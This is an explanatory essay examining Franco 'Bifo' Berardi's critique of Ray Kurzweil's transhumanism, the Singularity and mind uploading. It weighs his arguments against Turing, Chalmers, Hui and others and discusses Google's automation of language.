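# Franco "Bifo" Berardi's critique of transhumanism and the Singularity

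## Who is Franco Berardi, and what is he arguing against?

Franco Berardi, an Italian media theorist better known as "Bifo", has argued against transhumanism and the Singularity since 2014. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Its best-known forecaster, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects people to merge with their machines. He also predicts the Singularity, a period of technical change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Berardi thinks this vision rests on a misunderstanding of what a mind is and serves capitalism as a programme for automating thought.

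Berardi (born in Bologna in 1949) studied aesthetics at the city's university and came to politics through the Italian far left. The Young Italian Communist Federation expelled him in 1967 over a pamphlet that ended with a Maoist slogan (Goddard, 2005, *1968–1977–1999 and Beyond*). He then joined Potere Operaio ("Workers' Power"), a group active in the factories. His time there ended in 1971, after Antonio Negri and others took him aside for publishing his first book, *Contro il lavoro* ("Against Work"), without consulting them. Berardi did not accept that an organisation should lead a movement, and he became a voice of the more anarchic wing of Autonomia, a radical 1970s movement that organised outside the parties and unions. In 1976 he helped to found Radio Alice, a pirate station in Bologna that put callers straight on air. The police shut it down in March 1977. He met the psychoanalyst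 Félix Guattari while living in Paris, according to A-Desk's interview and short biography, *Franco “Bifo” Berardi. Times of Mutation* (2017). Berardi has used Guattari's vocabulary in nearly everything he has written since.

### General intellect and semiocapital

Autonomia wanted work for everyone, but not much of it. The belief that this was feasible drew heavily on the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages in Karl Marx's notebooks, the *Grundrisse*. *Brain Theory Between Utopia and Dystopia* notes that the fragment particularly influenced the Italian autonomists. In it, Marx uses the term "general intellect" for society's shared knowledge once it has become a productive force. In his doctoral dissertation, *And. Phenomenology of the End*, Berardi (2014) follows Marx's reasoning closely. Machines are stored knowledge, and as they improve, output depends less on hours worked and more on the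 science built into the equipment, so the labour society needs falls towards zero. Yet capital still measures wealth in hours of labour, and the time saved becomes more work instead of free time.

A driver who follows a phone's directions is using the general intellect. The route draws on satellite engineering, geometry, map-making and the movements of thousands of other phones, and no single worker could have produced it. Berardi thinks that knowledge of this kind could already have given people much shorter working days, but that the cultural grip of accumulation, which Marx underrated, prevented this. He also claims that working time is rising again after a dip in the later twentieth century. This claim is hard to judge from contracted hours because he defines labour broadly. In a passage that Goddard quotes, he counts the uninterrupted stimulation of attention by digital networks as part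 of the expansion of labour time.

Berardi uses the word semiocapital for the kind of capitalism that profits from this attention. In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma*, Berardi (2014) defines it by the accumulation of signs as economic assets. To profit from attention, memory, language and imagination, a company has to place automatic procedures inside those activities. In this report, cognitive automation means the replacement of mental acts by such procedures. On a video app, for example, the next clip starts before the viewer has chosen one, the search box completes a half-typed phrase, and the owner sells the resulting viewing time to advertisers.

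Berardi treats finance as the extreme case. An industrial capitalist may not care whether the factory produces chickens or books, but has to sell something useful to recover the investment. Digital production removes much of the handling of physical things. On Berardi's account, financial trading removes the useful product as well, and money grows by circulating. He concludes that cars, books and bread become unnecessary for profit. That is an overstatement, because he himself says that financial gains depend on debt and on the plunder of existing resources, and debtors still have to earn their repayments, usually by making or doing something another person wants.

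A more durable part of Berardi's theory is the limit he sees in human attention. He distinguishes cyberspace, the sphere of connected minds and machines, which can grow without end, from cybertime, the time a human organism has for attention. For example, an inbox can double in size overnight without its owner reading any faster. Marx described cyclical crises of overproduction, but Berardi argues that overproduction is permanent under semiocapital because the supply of signs always exceeds the attention available to take them in.

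Others call much the same thing cognitive capitalism, an economy in which knowledge and mental labour are the main source of profit. Artbrain lists Berardi among the pioneers of that idea, together with Negri, Silvia Federici, Maurizio Lazzarato and Mario Tronti. Berardi's term, "semiocapitalism", shifts the emphasis from what workers know to the signs themselves, among which he includes money. It also covers the nervous strain of processing those signs.

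Berardi was once enthusiastic about the internet. He made friends in San Francisco's cyberculture scene in the late 1980s, and he told A-Desk that in the early 1990s he and others had seen the internet as a liberating utopia. He worked to promote it after returning to Italy. He began writing *And* in 1996, around the time he concluded that the utopia had to be compared with the psychological reality of the people using the internet.

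### Conjunction and connection

Most of Berardi's later argument depends on a contrast between two ways of understanding another person, which he calls conjunction and connection. Conjunction is understanding through empathy and context, where no code fixes the meaning in advance. Connection is understanding by complying with a code that both sides already share. Conjunction is needed when a friend says "I'm fine" in a flat voice while looking at the floor, because the listener has to work out from the situation what the words leave out. Using a cash machine is an example of connection, since the machine checks only whether the four digits are correct and the customer's tone of voice makes no difference.

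Berardi takes his own illustration from *War and Peace*, where Prince Andrei objects to comparing war with chess. A knight is always stronger than a pawn, Andrei says, but a battalion is sometimes stronger than a division, and nobody can know in advance when. In Berardi's terms, chess is connective and battle is conjunctive. Berardi finds a similar distinction in Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, who separated areas where someone has already decided what is relevant from areas where the problem is to find out what is relevant.

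Berardi claims that connection is displacing conjunction as the main form of human communication. Following the philosopher Paolo Virno, he thinks the process began long before computers, as language, with its conventional rules, wore away immediate empathy, and he sees the digital network as its end point. Machines and people must conform to a common format before they can connect, so every extension of the network makes more of life conform.

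Berardi accepts that the difference is one of degree, and that people shaped by connective technology keep some conjunctive sensibility. For example, people can read irritation into a full stop at the end of a text message. This concession makes the contrast more plausible but the historical claim harder to test, because it leaves open how much of each there is and how to measure it. Some of his evidence is also thin. He told A-Desk he had read that 80 per cent of two-year-olds spend four hours a day in front of a screen and learn more words from machines than from human voices, but he named no study, so the figure should carry little weight.

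### Kurzweil's case

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil says that people expect the future to arrive at the pace they have recently experienced, which he calls the intuitive linear view. But information technology, he argues, improves exponentially. Its power doubles about every year, whether measured by price-performance, bandwidth or capacity. He estimates that the rate of technical progress in general doubles only every decade, which would still bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's pace during the twenty-first century.

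A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years, which Kurzweil rounds to a thousand. It grows by a factor of about a million in twenty years and about a billion in thirty. After five years the factor is only 32, roughly 3 per cent of its value after ten, and half of the decade's gain comes in the tenth year, when the factor rises from 512 to 1,024. A sensible observer in the middle of the decade can therefore badly underestimate how large the quantity will be at the end.

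The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Ten years yield a factor of about 100 if each doubling takes eighteen months, but only 32 if it takes two years. So the interval has to hold steady or shorten. Kurzweil expected it to shorten. In an interview published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, he cuts the time for a billionfold gain from thirty years to twenty-five, which implies a doubling about every ten months.

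Miniaturisation alone cannot produce the thousandfold gain. In a passage Berardi quotes, Kurzweil says components shrink by a factor of about four per linear dimension per decade. That makes room for sixteen times as many components on a flat chip and sixty-four times as many in a solid block. The rest of the gain has to come from faster components, better design or cheaper manufacture, and all of this work needs continued funding.

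Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect the price-performance of computing to keep improving exponentially. First, it had already done so for over a century, starting well before the integrated circuit, so new technologies had repeatedly taken over from old ones. Second, he compares technical progress to a gas, which follows reliable laws as a whole even though the path of a single molecule is unpredictable. The historical record is the better argument, because physicists can explain a gas's behaviour from the mechanics of its molecules, but nothing comparable guarantees that engineers will find the next technology on schedule.

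From the trend he derives a forecast for machine intelligence. On hardware, he estimates that matching the functions of the brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. By 2030 the same sum would buy a thousand times as much, which is about what ten yearly doublings give. On software, he proposes to learn the brain's methods by studying it in ever finer detail. He told MIT Technology Review that scanners outside the skull lack the resolution for this, so the scanning tip has to be beside the neurons. He proposes sending nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, through every capillary. He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and effective models of the whole brain to arrive by the middle of that decade, though in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* he gave 2029 as the date the work would be finished. Human-level AI would follow by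 the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil predicts that humans will next merge with machines. Nanobots would keep the body healthy, reverse ageing, create virtual reality from within the nervous system and link brains directly to one another. He expects the artificial part of human thinking to predominate in the 2030s, because biological intelligence is more or less fixed in capacity while artificial intelligence doubles every year. Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a different physical system. In the extracts Berardi reproduces, Kurzweil says that this would capture personality, memory, skills and history, and that the new mind would need a body because so much human thought concerns physical needs and desires.

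He sets the Singularity itself at 2045. By then, he predicts, machines that can redesign themselves will be improving too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, and the artificial intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In an interview with Science Friday about his later book, he said he was keeping to that date.

Kurzweil is more careful than critics sometimes suggest. He warns that the tools that cure cancer could also help a terrorist build a virus, and he asked the US Congress for a crash programme of defences. He also distinguishes building AI from uploading minds. When asked whether engineers would simply copy a brain into a supercomputer, he said the main benefit of studying the brain would be more techniques for building AI. Human-level machines could therefore arrive even if nobody ever uploads a mind. Berardi's view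 that consciousness depends on living in time and facing death is an objection to uploading, so it doesn't count against the forecast of human-level machines.

### Berardi's replies in order

Most of Berardi's answers appeared with e-flux, a New York art platform and journal. The dissertation and the 2014 and 2019 essays mention Kurzweil; the other essays deal with the automation of thought more broadly.

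- "Transhuman" (2014), the eighth chapter of the dissertation that Berardi published at Aalto University in Helsinki, discusses Kurzweil, humanism and the self.
- *The Neuroplastic Dilemma* (December 2014) is about determinism, cognitive automation and the brain's capacity to change; he returned to it in a 2017 lecture, e-flux's *Is There a Way Out?* (2017).
- Berardi (2016), in *Engineering Self*, takes up data profiles and virtual reality.
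- Berardi (2019), in *(Sensitive) Consciousness and Time*, subtitled "Against the Transhumanist Utopia", separates intelligence from consciousness.
- Berardi (2023), in *Unheimlich*, written in March after the release of ChatGPT, is about intelligent machines and social disorder.
- Berardi (2023), in *The Completion*, from June, turns to language models and attempts to give them ethical rules.
- Berardi (2025), in *Chaos and the Automaton*, the first collection of his e-flux essays, reprints all five of the essays above.

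## Why does Berardi think a mind cannot be copied into a machine?

Berardi objects to mind uploading because he thinks even a flawless copy would lack what makes the original a conscious self. In "Transhuman" he agrees that durable parts will be able to replace human bodies within a few decades, and he allows that computation might reproduce a body perfectly and perhaps even a brain. By 2019 he was more doubtful, writing that he did not think Kurzweil's project was technologically well founded. Both times he added that feasibility was not his point.

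Taken together, the two texts give an argument in five steps:

1. Computers work on discrete units, which are separate items that a finite amount of information can fully describe.
2. Experience is continuous. A person lives it as a flow in time, and no list of separate units captures that flow.
3. To be a self is to feel this flow, which includes some awareness, perhaps subconscious, that one's own body is decaying and will die.
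4. Computation can reproduce what a person does, but it leaves this awareness out.
5. A computed replica could therefore behave exactly like a person without experiencing anything.

A computer can store and play all the separate notes in a musical score. But a listener hears the last note as an ending only because the earlier ones are still somehow present. Berardi thinks a whole life is like this, and that a brain scan would record its separate parts but not the experience of them together.

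### Duration and death

Berardi takes his idea of lived time from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who called it duration. The past carries on into the present and alters it, so duration, unlike clock time, does not consist of identical units.

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson criticized a view of nature that he illustrated with a passage from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe at one instant and could calculate the whole past and future from them. Bergson replied that on this view everything is given at the start and nothing new can happen, whereas real duration means invention. Berardi thinks Kurzweil makes Laplace's mistake about people by assuming that a computer can calculate a person from the recorded state of a brain.

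Berardi offers memory as an example. People re-create the past each time they remember it, and it changes as they move away from it. Rachel, an android in the film *Blade Runner*, has implanted memories, and Berardi accepts that engineers might achieve this. He doubts that they could produce a living memory, which changes along with the self. The example is weak, because a program can also rewrite a record every time it reads it, in light of what has happened since. Berardi needs the further claim that somebody feels the change, and for that he turns to Martin Heidegger.

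Heidegger's word for human existence, *Dasein*, means "being there": finding oneself in a particular place and time. He also described it as "being towards death". On Berardi's reading, people live with a constant sense of using themselves up, which differs from the fear of any particular danger and is a condition of joy as well as pain. In *Unheimlich*, Berardi (2023) says more simply that time contains joy, decay and death, and that mathematics cannot grasp them. He supports the link between experience and death by deriving "experience" from a Latin verb for dying. His argument doesn't need this etymology, which is wrong because *experiri* means to try or test and is unrelated to *perire*, to perish.

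Berardi's third source is the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who asks in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009) who feels a person's feelings. Berardi says that people have to know what a self is before they can download one, and that Kurzweil ignores the question. That complaint about Kurzweil is fair, but Metzinger's account could also be used against Berardi. Metzinger describes conscious experience as an internal construct and a very selective way of representing information, and Berardi reports that he treats the self as a kind of illusory projection. If a brain builds the self out of selected information, copying that information looks like a promising way to copy the self.

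### Two meanings of "singularity"

Kurzweil's choice of the word "Singularity" also bothers Berardi. Kurzweil borrowed it from the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In the philosophical tradition that Berardi traces from Bergson to Guattari, singularity with a small s means the uniqueness of an event, which cannot happen again.

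Berardi's complaint about the word "singularity" is weak, because mathematicians have long used it for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. But the contrast he draws clarifies his objection to uploading. A mind stored as data can be run twice, so uploading would preserve people by making them repeatable, and Berardi thinks being unrepeatable is part of being someone.

### Intelligence and sensibility

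Berardi defines intelligence as the ability to decide between "decidable" alternatives, and consciousness as the ability to decide between "undecidable" ones. Intelligence is enough to find the winning move in a chess problem, but deciding whether to tell a dying friend an unwelcome truth takes consciousness, because no rule settles the matter. He prefers the word "sensibility" to "consciousness", which he thinks spiritualists and idealists have abused.

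The distinction builds on *Homo Deus* (2015) by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari says that until recently only conscious beings could play chess, drive cars or diagnose diseases, but computers are now catching up. He warns that humans may lose their economic value "because intelligence is decoupling from consciousness", according to the quotation site Quotewise. When Berardi quotes the sentence in 2019, he replaces "consciousness" with "sensibility". He had said earlier in the essay that he would replace the word, but he does not mark the change in the quotation, and he keeps "consciousness" in the next sentence.

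Harari is talking about jobs that machines can do without being conscious. For Berardi, sensibility includes ethical, aesthetic and erotic judgement, so the substitution makes Harari appear to say that intelligence is also separating from morality.

Defining consciousness as the ability to decide causes a problem for Berardi. Other people can observe that ability, and chatbots already give verdicts on moral dilemmas. If consciousness were only the ability to reach such verdicts, a machine could have it. Berardi could answer that a verdict without feeling is not a real decision, but then feeling, not the ability to decide, would define consciousness. Later in the same essay he calls consciousness "the cognitive implication of death", which fits the argument from duration much better.

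### An objection that Turing had already answered

To support his claim that a machine that works on discrete units cannot have continuous experience, Berardi cites *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He credits Hofstadter with saying, on page 598, that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine and that one therefore cannot expect to mimic its behaviour with a discrete-state system. A discrete-state machine jumps from one definite state to another with nothing in between, like an idealised light switch.

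The passage is the seventh of nine objections to the idea that machines can think, which Alan Turing listed and replied to in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Berardi's ellipsis removes the phrase "It may be argued that". That phrase shows that Turing was reporting the conclusion, not endorsing it. Hofstadter's book discusses Turing's paper, so Berardi probably found the passage there and mistook it for Hofstadter's view.

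Turing agreed that the nervous system is continuous, and that a small error about the size of an incoming nerve impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one. But he thought a discrete machine could still imitate a continuous one well. His example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what an analyser will print when asked for π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Anyone who sees only the printed answers will then find it very hard to tell the machines apart. By the same reasoning, an upload would only have to do the sort of thing the original person does, not exactly what that person would have done on a given day.

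Turing also remarked that, strictly speaking, discrete-state machines do not exist, because "Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but engineers ignore them because they make no practical difference. So a computer, as a physical object, is as continuous as a brain. Brains are not purely continuous either. The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* explains that neurons typically signal by how often they fire, which varies by degrees, but each firing is a separate spike.

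Berardi concedes that people consist of discrete matter, "atoms of non living matter", and nonetheless feel continuously. This seriously weakens his argument, because if lifeless atoms can add up to continuous experience, the discreteness of a computer's parts cannot by itself rule it out. He calls the passage from discrete matter to continuous experience a "quantum leap" and identifies it with sensibility, but that does not explain why only organisms should be able to make it. He also appeals to Zeno's paradox, in which a walker has to cover half the distance before the whole, and so on without end. But the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. Philosophers may still find motion puzzling, but the puzzle applies to robots as much as to people.

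Despite his disclaimer, Berardi also argues in the chapter about feasibility. He says that living creatures meet millions of different situations and sense each one differently, so building an equally flexible artefact is an infinite task. But millions is a finite number, and the Hofstadter passage he quotes is about how very many rules, on many levels, could make a machine flexible. Turing had addressed a similar worry. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light showing red and green together, but argued that people may still obey laws of nature they know nothing about. He also suggested building a machine that learns as a child does, so that its makers would not have to foresee everything.

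Berardi's best defence is that Turing was talking about behaviour. Berardi can accept that an interrogator might be unable to tell a machine from a person by its typed answers. The sense of duration, he writes in "Transhuman", is "not behaviour, but suffering", and in *The Neuroplastic Dilemma* he says that an artefact can develop intelligent behaviour but not experience. This puts him close to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes as denying that any mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse". Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and that in practice people follow the polite convention that everyone thinks.

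Berardi could say that humans have better grounds for extending this courtesy to one another than to machines, since they share a kind of body and a common fate. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that machines have experience, but Berardi makes the much stronger claim that no artefact can have it. Also, if even perfect imitation is no evidence of experience, then a machine's success or failure at imitating humans cannot count for or against his claim.

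### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A philosopher can agree that experience is more than behaviour and still expect a good enough copy of a mind to have experiences. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He contrasts it with biological theories, which hold that only living things can be conscious. Berardi is closer to the biological view, though his reasons concern time and death more than chemistry. He accuses transhumanists of following Descartes in treating the mind as separable from the body. Functionalists need not do this, because they think a mind always requires some physical system. Kurzweil also expects an uploaded mind to need a body.

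David Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a gradual replacement. A tiny device learns what one neuron does and takes its place, receiving the same inputs and giving the same outputs. Others follow until no neurons remain. The person's behaviour never changes, and neither does anything the person says about being conscious. Chalmers sees three possibilities:

- Consciousness disappears suddenly. A single neuron, or some even smaller part, would then make the difference between a full inner life and none.
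- It fades. Some people would then see, for example, only in black and white while sincerely believing that they saw in colour.
- It stays throughout. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too.

The case challenges Berardi's view because the patient would go on talking about growing old and lying awake at night, and it is hard to say which replacement would end the patient's sense of duration. Chalmers adds that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so it is no more mysterious how silicon could.

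Chalmers explicitly assumes that computers can reproduce the workings of every relevant part of the brain. Berardi cannot easily dispute this after allowing for a perfect replica. He could better answer with Chalmers's own observation that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, even though a simulated computer is a computer. Duration, like wetness, might be missing from the simulation. The patient's testimony would not show whether it was missing, because the procedure guarantees the same words whether or not the feeling survives. But Berardi would then have to accept that people could lose part of their experience without noticing, which is awkward because he bases the self on self-perception and proposes replacing Descartes's formula with "I feel therefore I am".

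Berardi's case is stronger if the question is whether the copy would be the same person. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact and creates a second conscious being, DigiDave. We would naturally regard the original, BioDave, as Dave and DigiDave as a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the original brain would turn the copy into Dave. Yet if engineers replaced 1 per cent of the brain each month for 100 months, Dave would seem to survive every stage. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate before undergoing one. Philosophers disagree about the closely related case of a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent accepted or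 leaned towards the view that the person dies.

So an upload might have a rich inner life of its own, and the original person might still have died. If so, much of what Berardi says about singularity with a small s would be right, even without his claim that the copy feels nothing.

### Machines with feedback

Berardi often describes computation as a chain in which each step determines the next. In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma* he says that one can imagine a perfect android only by assuming that conscious behaviour results from such a chain. The philosopher Yuk Hui, whom Berardi cites in his 2019 essay, objects to this view of machines, although he is responding to John Searle and other critics of AI. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) argues that these critics have an eighteenth-century machine in mind. In a mechanical watch, one gear drives the next, and the whole watch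 stops if a gear fails. Modern machines are recursive: they feed results back into their operation, so they can correct errors and learn from unexpected events. Hui notes that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, claimed in 1948 that feedback had overcome the opposition between Newton's mechanism and Bergson's vitalism.

If Wiener was right, Berardi cannot use Bergson against computers just by comparing them to Laplace's calculable universe. A program that learns from its surroundings does more than carry out what its makers put into it. Determinism does not separate humans from machines either, because engineers can add a random element to a computer, as Turing pointed out. But a thermostat also has feedback, and it presumably feels nothing. Hui himself calls machine reflection purely formal and insufficient for dealing with content. Hui's objection therefore counts more against Berardi's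 picture of computation than against Berardi's claim about experience.

### A machine that can die

If awareness of decay is what makes a self, a machine that decays might qualify. Hardware wears out, and engineers could build a robot that monitors its own deterioration, predicts its end and changes its plans accordingly. Berardi's own choice of film suggests this possibility. In the chapter after "Transhuman", he quotes Priss, one of four androids in *Blade Runner* who come to Earth to find the only man able to extend their lives. Berardi applies her line, "We are stupid, then we'll die", to humanity, but Priss herself also fits Heidegger's description closely.

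Berardi would presumably answer that predicting a breakdown is not the same as dreading it. But then the machine falls short because it does not feel, and its mortality is irrelevant. Explicit awareness of death would also be too strict a requirement for living things, since a newborn can feel pain without knowing that it will die. Berardi partly avoids this problem by counting a subconscious awareness of bodily decay, but this looser condition makes it harder to say what the deteriorating robot would lack.

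Berardi could make a better case from irreversibility, though it would apply only to machines that can be copied or restored. Early in "Transhuman" he quotes the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who asked whether anything can happen to a computer. In one sense nothing can, if its owner can save its state beforehand and restore it afterwards. People have no backup, and a bereavement permanently remains part of a person's life. The backup is a large part of uploading's appeal, so this would explain why uploading might destroy what it was meant to save. Whether a computer can be restored depends on how people build and run it. A machine that nobody could copy or restore would have only one life, and Berardi gives no independent reason why it could not experience that life.

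## Why does he call transhumanism an ideology of capitalism?

Berardi thinks transhumanism can do harm even if nobody ever uploads a mind. In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma*, he argues that determinism is false as a description of living things but effective as a strategy. Companies can make people more predictable by building automatic steps into how they read, write, remember and choose. He calls transhumanism the ideological foundation of this strategy. He does not explain how the ideology helps, but presumably anyone who believes a mind is a computation will see little loss in automating it.

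His example of the false description comes from genetics. He says the Human Genome Project began from the assumption that genes determine an organism's life, and that scientists later stressed epigenesis, by which he means the unpredictable effect of the environment on development. He describes genes as only a palette. Identical twins, for example, can grow to different heights if one goes hungry as a child.

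This is a good argument against genetic determinism, but not against determinism in general, because hunger is also a cause. Berardi's political point still holds, since a company can profit from influencing behaviour whether or not determinism is true. For example, a supermarket sells more sweets by putting them beside the till, even though it cannot predict what any one customer will do.

In "Transhuman", Berardi gives the idea a longer history by quoting the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling Adam that he had no fixed nature and could shape himself. For Berardi, humanism begins in the space left by this lack of a fixed nature, where people use language to make their own laws instead of copying nature's. Now that automatic procedures run through language, he says, technology is filling the space that God left empty. He exaggerates, because grammar and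 etiquette constrained speech long before computers. But unlike grammar, a writing tool can belong to a company, which can change its rules overnight and profit from the result.

### How a prediction becomes a prescription

Berardi's main example is Google, which he says captures attention and translates acts of thought into automatic sequences. In *Engineering Self*, he explains that a company records what large numbers of people do, extracts statistical patterns from the record and projects them back onto the same people, so that the record comes to prescribe what they do. He calls the outcome "engendered determinism", a predictability that companies produce instead of merely finding it.

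Search suggestions show how this could work. Suppose 100 people a day start typing "is coffee". Without suggestions, 40 of them would add "bad for you" and the other 60 would type something else. The search engine suggests the most common ending to everyone, and a third of the 60 accept it because it is quicker or makes them curious. The company then records 60 searches for "is coffee bad for you" instead of 40. This gives it stronger evidence that people want to know the answer, but its own suggestion produced a third of those searches. Publishers who follow search trends may then write more about the dangers of coffee, which gives later users more reason to ask.

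But Berardi goes further, saying that Google and other search engines can "shape and control our desires". In the example, 20 people changed their question without necessarily wanting anything new, and 40 ignored the suggestion. To show that search engines control desires, he would need evidence that they change what people want, and he gives none.

Google's Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to emails, is a real example of the same loop. According to Google's *Computer, respond to this email*, the answers that people choose or ignore help improve later suggestions. When Google tested Smart Reply on its own staff, the feature often suggested "I love you" as a reply to work emails. Google researcher Greg Corrado explains in Popular Science's *Google Inbox Will Start Using A.I. To Answer Emails For You* that the network gives more weight to phrases that occur more often.

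So Berardi is right that a machine can end up recommending what is common. Yet the staff objected, and the engineers changed the system to match the tone of the incoming email. They could correct the mistake easily because it was absurd. Nobody is likely to complain about "Sounds good!", even if it replaces a refusal that the writer would otherwise have taken the trouble to write.

### Kurzweil at Google

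Berardi uses Kurzweil's career to connect transhumanism with Google. He writes that Kurzweil proposed the concept of transhumanism in *The Singularity Is Near*, that Google hired him in 2012, and that he became director of Google Brain. Only the hiring date is right. Kurzweil joined as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language processing, according to Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012). Google Brain was a different team, which Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started in 2011. The concept of transhumanism also predates Kurzweil's book. Pilsch (2017), in *Transhumanism*, credits the futurist FM-2030, who published *UpWingers* in 1973, with naming the modern movement, and quotes a 1990 definition by the philosopher Max More.

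Even with the facts corrected, Kurzweil's job at Google is weak evidence that transhumanist ideas serve the company. According to insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014), he recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page offered him the independence he had enjoyed at his own company, along with "Google-scale resources". The offer shows that Page valued Kurzweil's work on AI, but not that Google needed anyone to believe in the Singularity. By then, Google had already been selling advertisements beside search results for over a decade.

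Days after starting at Google, Kurzweil told an interviewer that he expected most search queries to be answered one day "without you actually asking", according to the website TechYes. Answering queries this way would be a clear example of what Berardi means by pre-emption.

Kurzweil also worked on Smart Reply. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) describe a new version that compares larger features of a message instead of processing it word by word. They say that the way humans understand language inspired its layered design. By then, Smart Reply accounted for about 12 per cent of replies sent from Google's Inbox app on phones. A theory about the mind had therefore helped to automate some everyday uses of language in a commercial product. But the product did not depend on Kurzweil's transhumanism, since someone could accept that language has layers and still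 think uploading a mind is impossible.

### Competition and disgust at the body

In his 2019 essay, Berardi argues that competition favours intelligence without sensibility, his word for bodily feeling and ethical and aesthetic judgement. In business and war, people have to outwit their rivals, and scruples slow them down. For example, if one mortgage lender's staff delay an eviction because the borrower is ill, while another lender's software starts proceedings as soon as the law allows, the second lender recovers its money sooner, so it can offer cheaper loans and take customers from the first. Berardi thinks democracy and social solidarity once restrained this kind of competition, most successfully around 1968. He says financial capitalism has since brought back natural selection, with technology as its instrument.

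The argument fits the two lenders, but Berardi calls it "unequivocal" that the fittest organism is the one whose intelligence is free of sensibility. That doesn't follow from biology, where an organism is fit if it tends to leave offspring in its particular environment. Bacteria do this without intelligence, and human babies would die if nobody felt anything for them. Firms can also lose customers and skilled staff by being callous, and a law against evicting sick borrowers would remove the second lender's advantage. The result depends on the rules of the competition, as Berardi's own history implies.

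Kurzweil doesn't want to get rid of feeling, since he expects uploading a mind to preserve the whole personality. Berardi's argument works better as a warning about what markets might do with enhanced minds, whatever the inventors intended.

Berardi also claims that transhumanism starts from shame and disgust at having a human body. His evidence is mostly French literature, from Baudelaire to Houellebecq, which he says met Californian technology culture. Max More's "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999) would have been better evidence. In extracts that Pilsch reproduces, More tells nature that its work on humans is "glorious, yet deeply flawed" and refuses to tolerate "the tyranny of aging and death" any longer. But More is complaining about ageing and death more than expressing disgust, and people can want a new hip without hating their bodies. Even if transhumanism did start from shame and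 disgust, that would not show that it serves capital.

### The comparison with Nazism

Berardi also compares the transhumanist future with Nazism. He quotes the German philosopher Günther Anders, who imagined later generations, proud of their complete "co-mechanization", looking back on the Third Reich as "a minor, provincial experiment". Berardi concludes that Nazism was above all a cult of functionality, and that its perfected form would be transhuman entities performing inhuman tasks without human participation. He says he is interested only in the view's philosophical coherence and wants to avoid ethical scandal, but few readers will take the comparison as morally neutral.

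The comparison identifies one real danger. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to carry out an atrocity, and a fully automatic system would remove that obstacle. But functionality explains Nazism poorly, because the regime murdered people whose labour its war economy needed and chose them according to a racial doctrine.

Transhumanists also insist on consent. Sam Popowich, writing in the Marxist journal *New Proposals* (2021), quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that they typically emphasise "individual freedom and individual choice" in enhancement. Berardi says the transhumanist vision recalls the German attempt at a civilisation of the *Übermensch*, Nietzsche's term for a being who surpasses humanity. Bostrom, by contrast, says transhumanism has at least as much in common with the English liberal John Stuart Mill, because it is concerned with individual liberties and the welfare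 of all. A movement that lets people refuse enhancement is very different from a state that kills those it considers unfit.

Popowich is less reassured by the appeal to choice. He points out that J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist and forerunner of transhumanism, in 1923 defended selective breeding outside the womb and worried about "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Popowich also warns that enhanced workers could make everyone else obsolete. An accountant may be free to refuse a drug that lets colleagues concentrate for fourteen hours a day, but could lose the job as a result. Berardi's argument about competition explains this pressure much better than his comparison with Nazism.

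### Puritans and Cosmists

Berardi traces the transhumanist outlook partly to American Puritanism. He says the Puritans left Europe's past behind and related to God through words alone, in a language of yes and no that resembles the ones and zeros of computing, while Catholic missionaries in Mexico used images that people could interpret endlessly. This account of its origins is weak, since Leibniz, a German Lutheran, worked out binary arithmetic in the seventeenth century, and Berardi called transhumanism a Leibnizian dream in 2019. Binary code also doesn't remove ambiguity. A phone stores a painting of the Virgin as ones and zeros, and viewers can interpret it as freely as before.

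Russian Cosmism is a more serious precedent, and it makes transhumanism's link with capitalism harder to defend. Its founder, the nineteenth-century Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, refused to accept death as humanity's natural fate. He called universal resurrection "the common task", according to *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*. The Berliner's *Resurrection for everyone* recounts that he wanted to bring past generations back physically and send the surplus population into space. Many transhumanists regard him as their founding saint, although New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* describes the idea of uploading minds to the cloud as essentially Californian.

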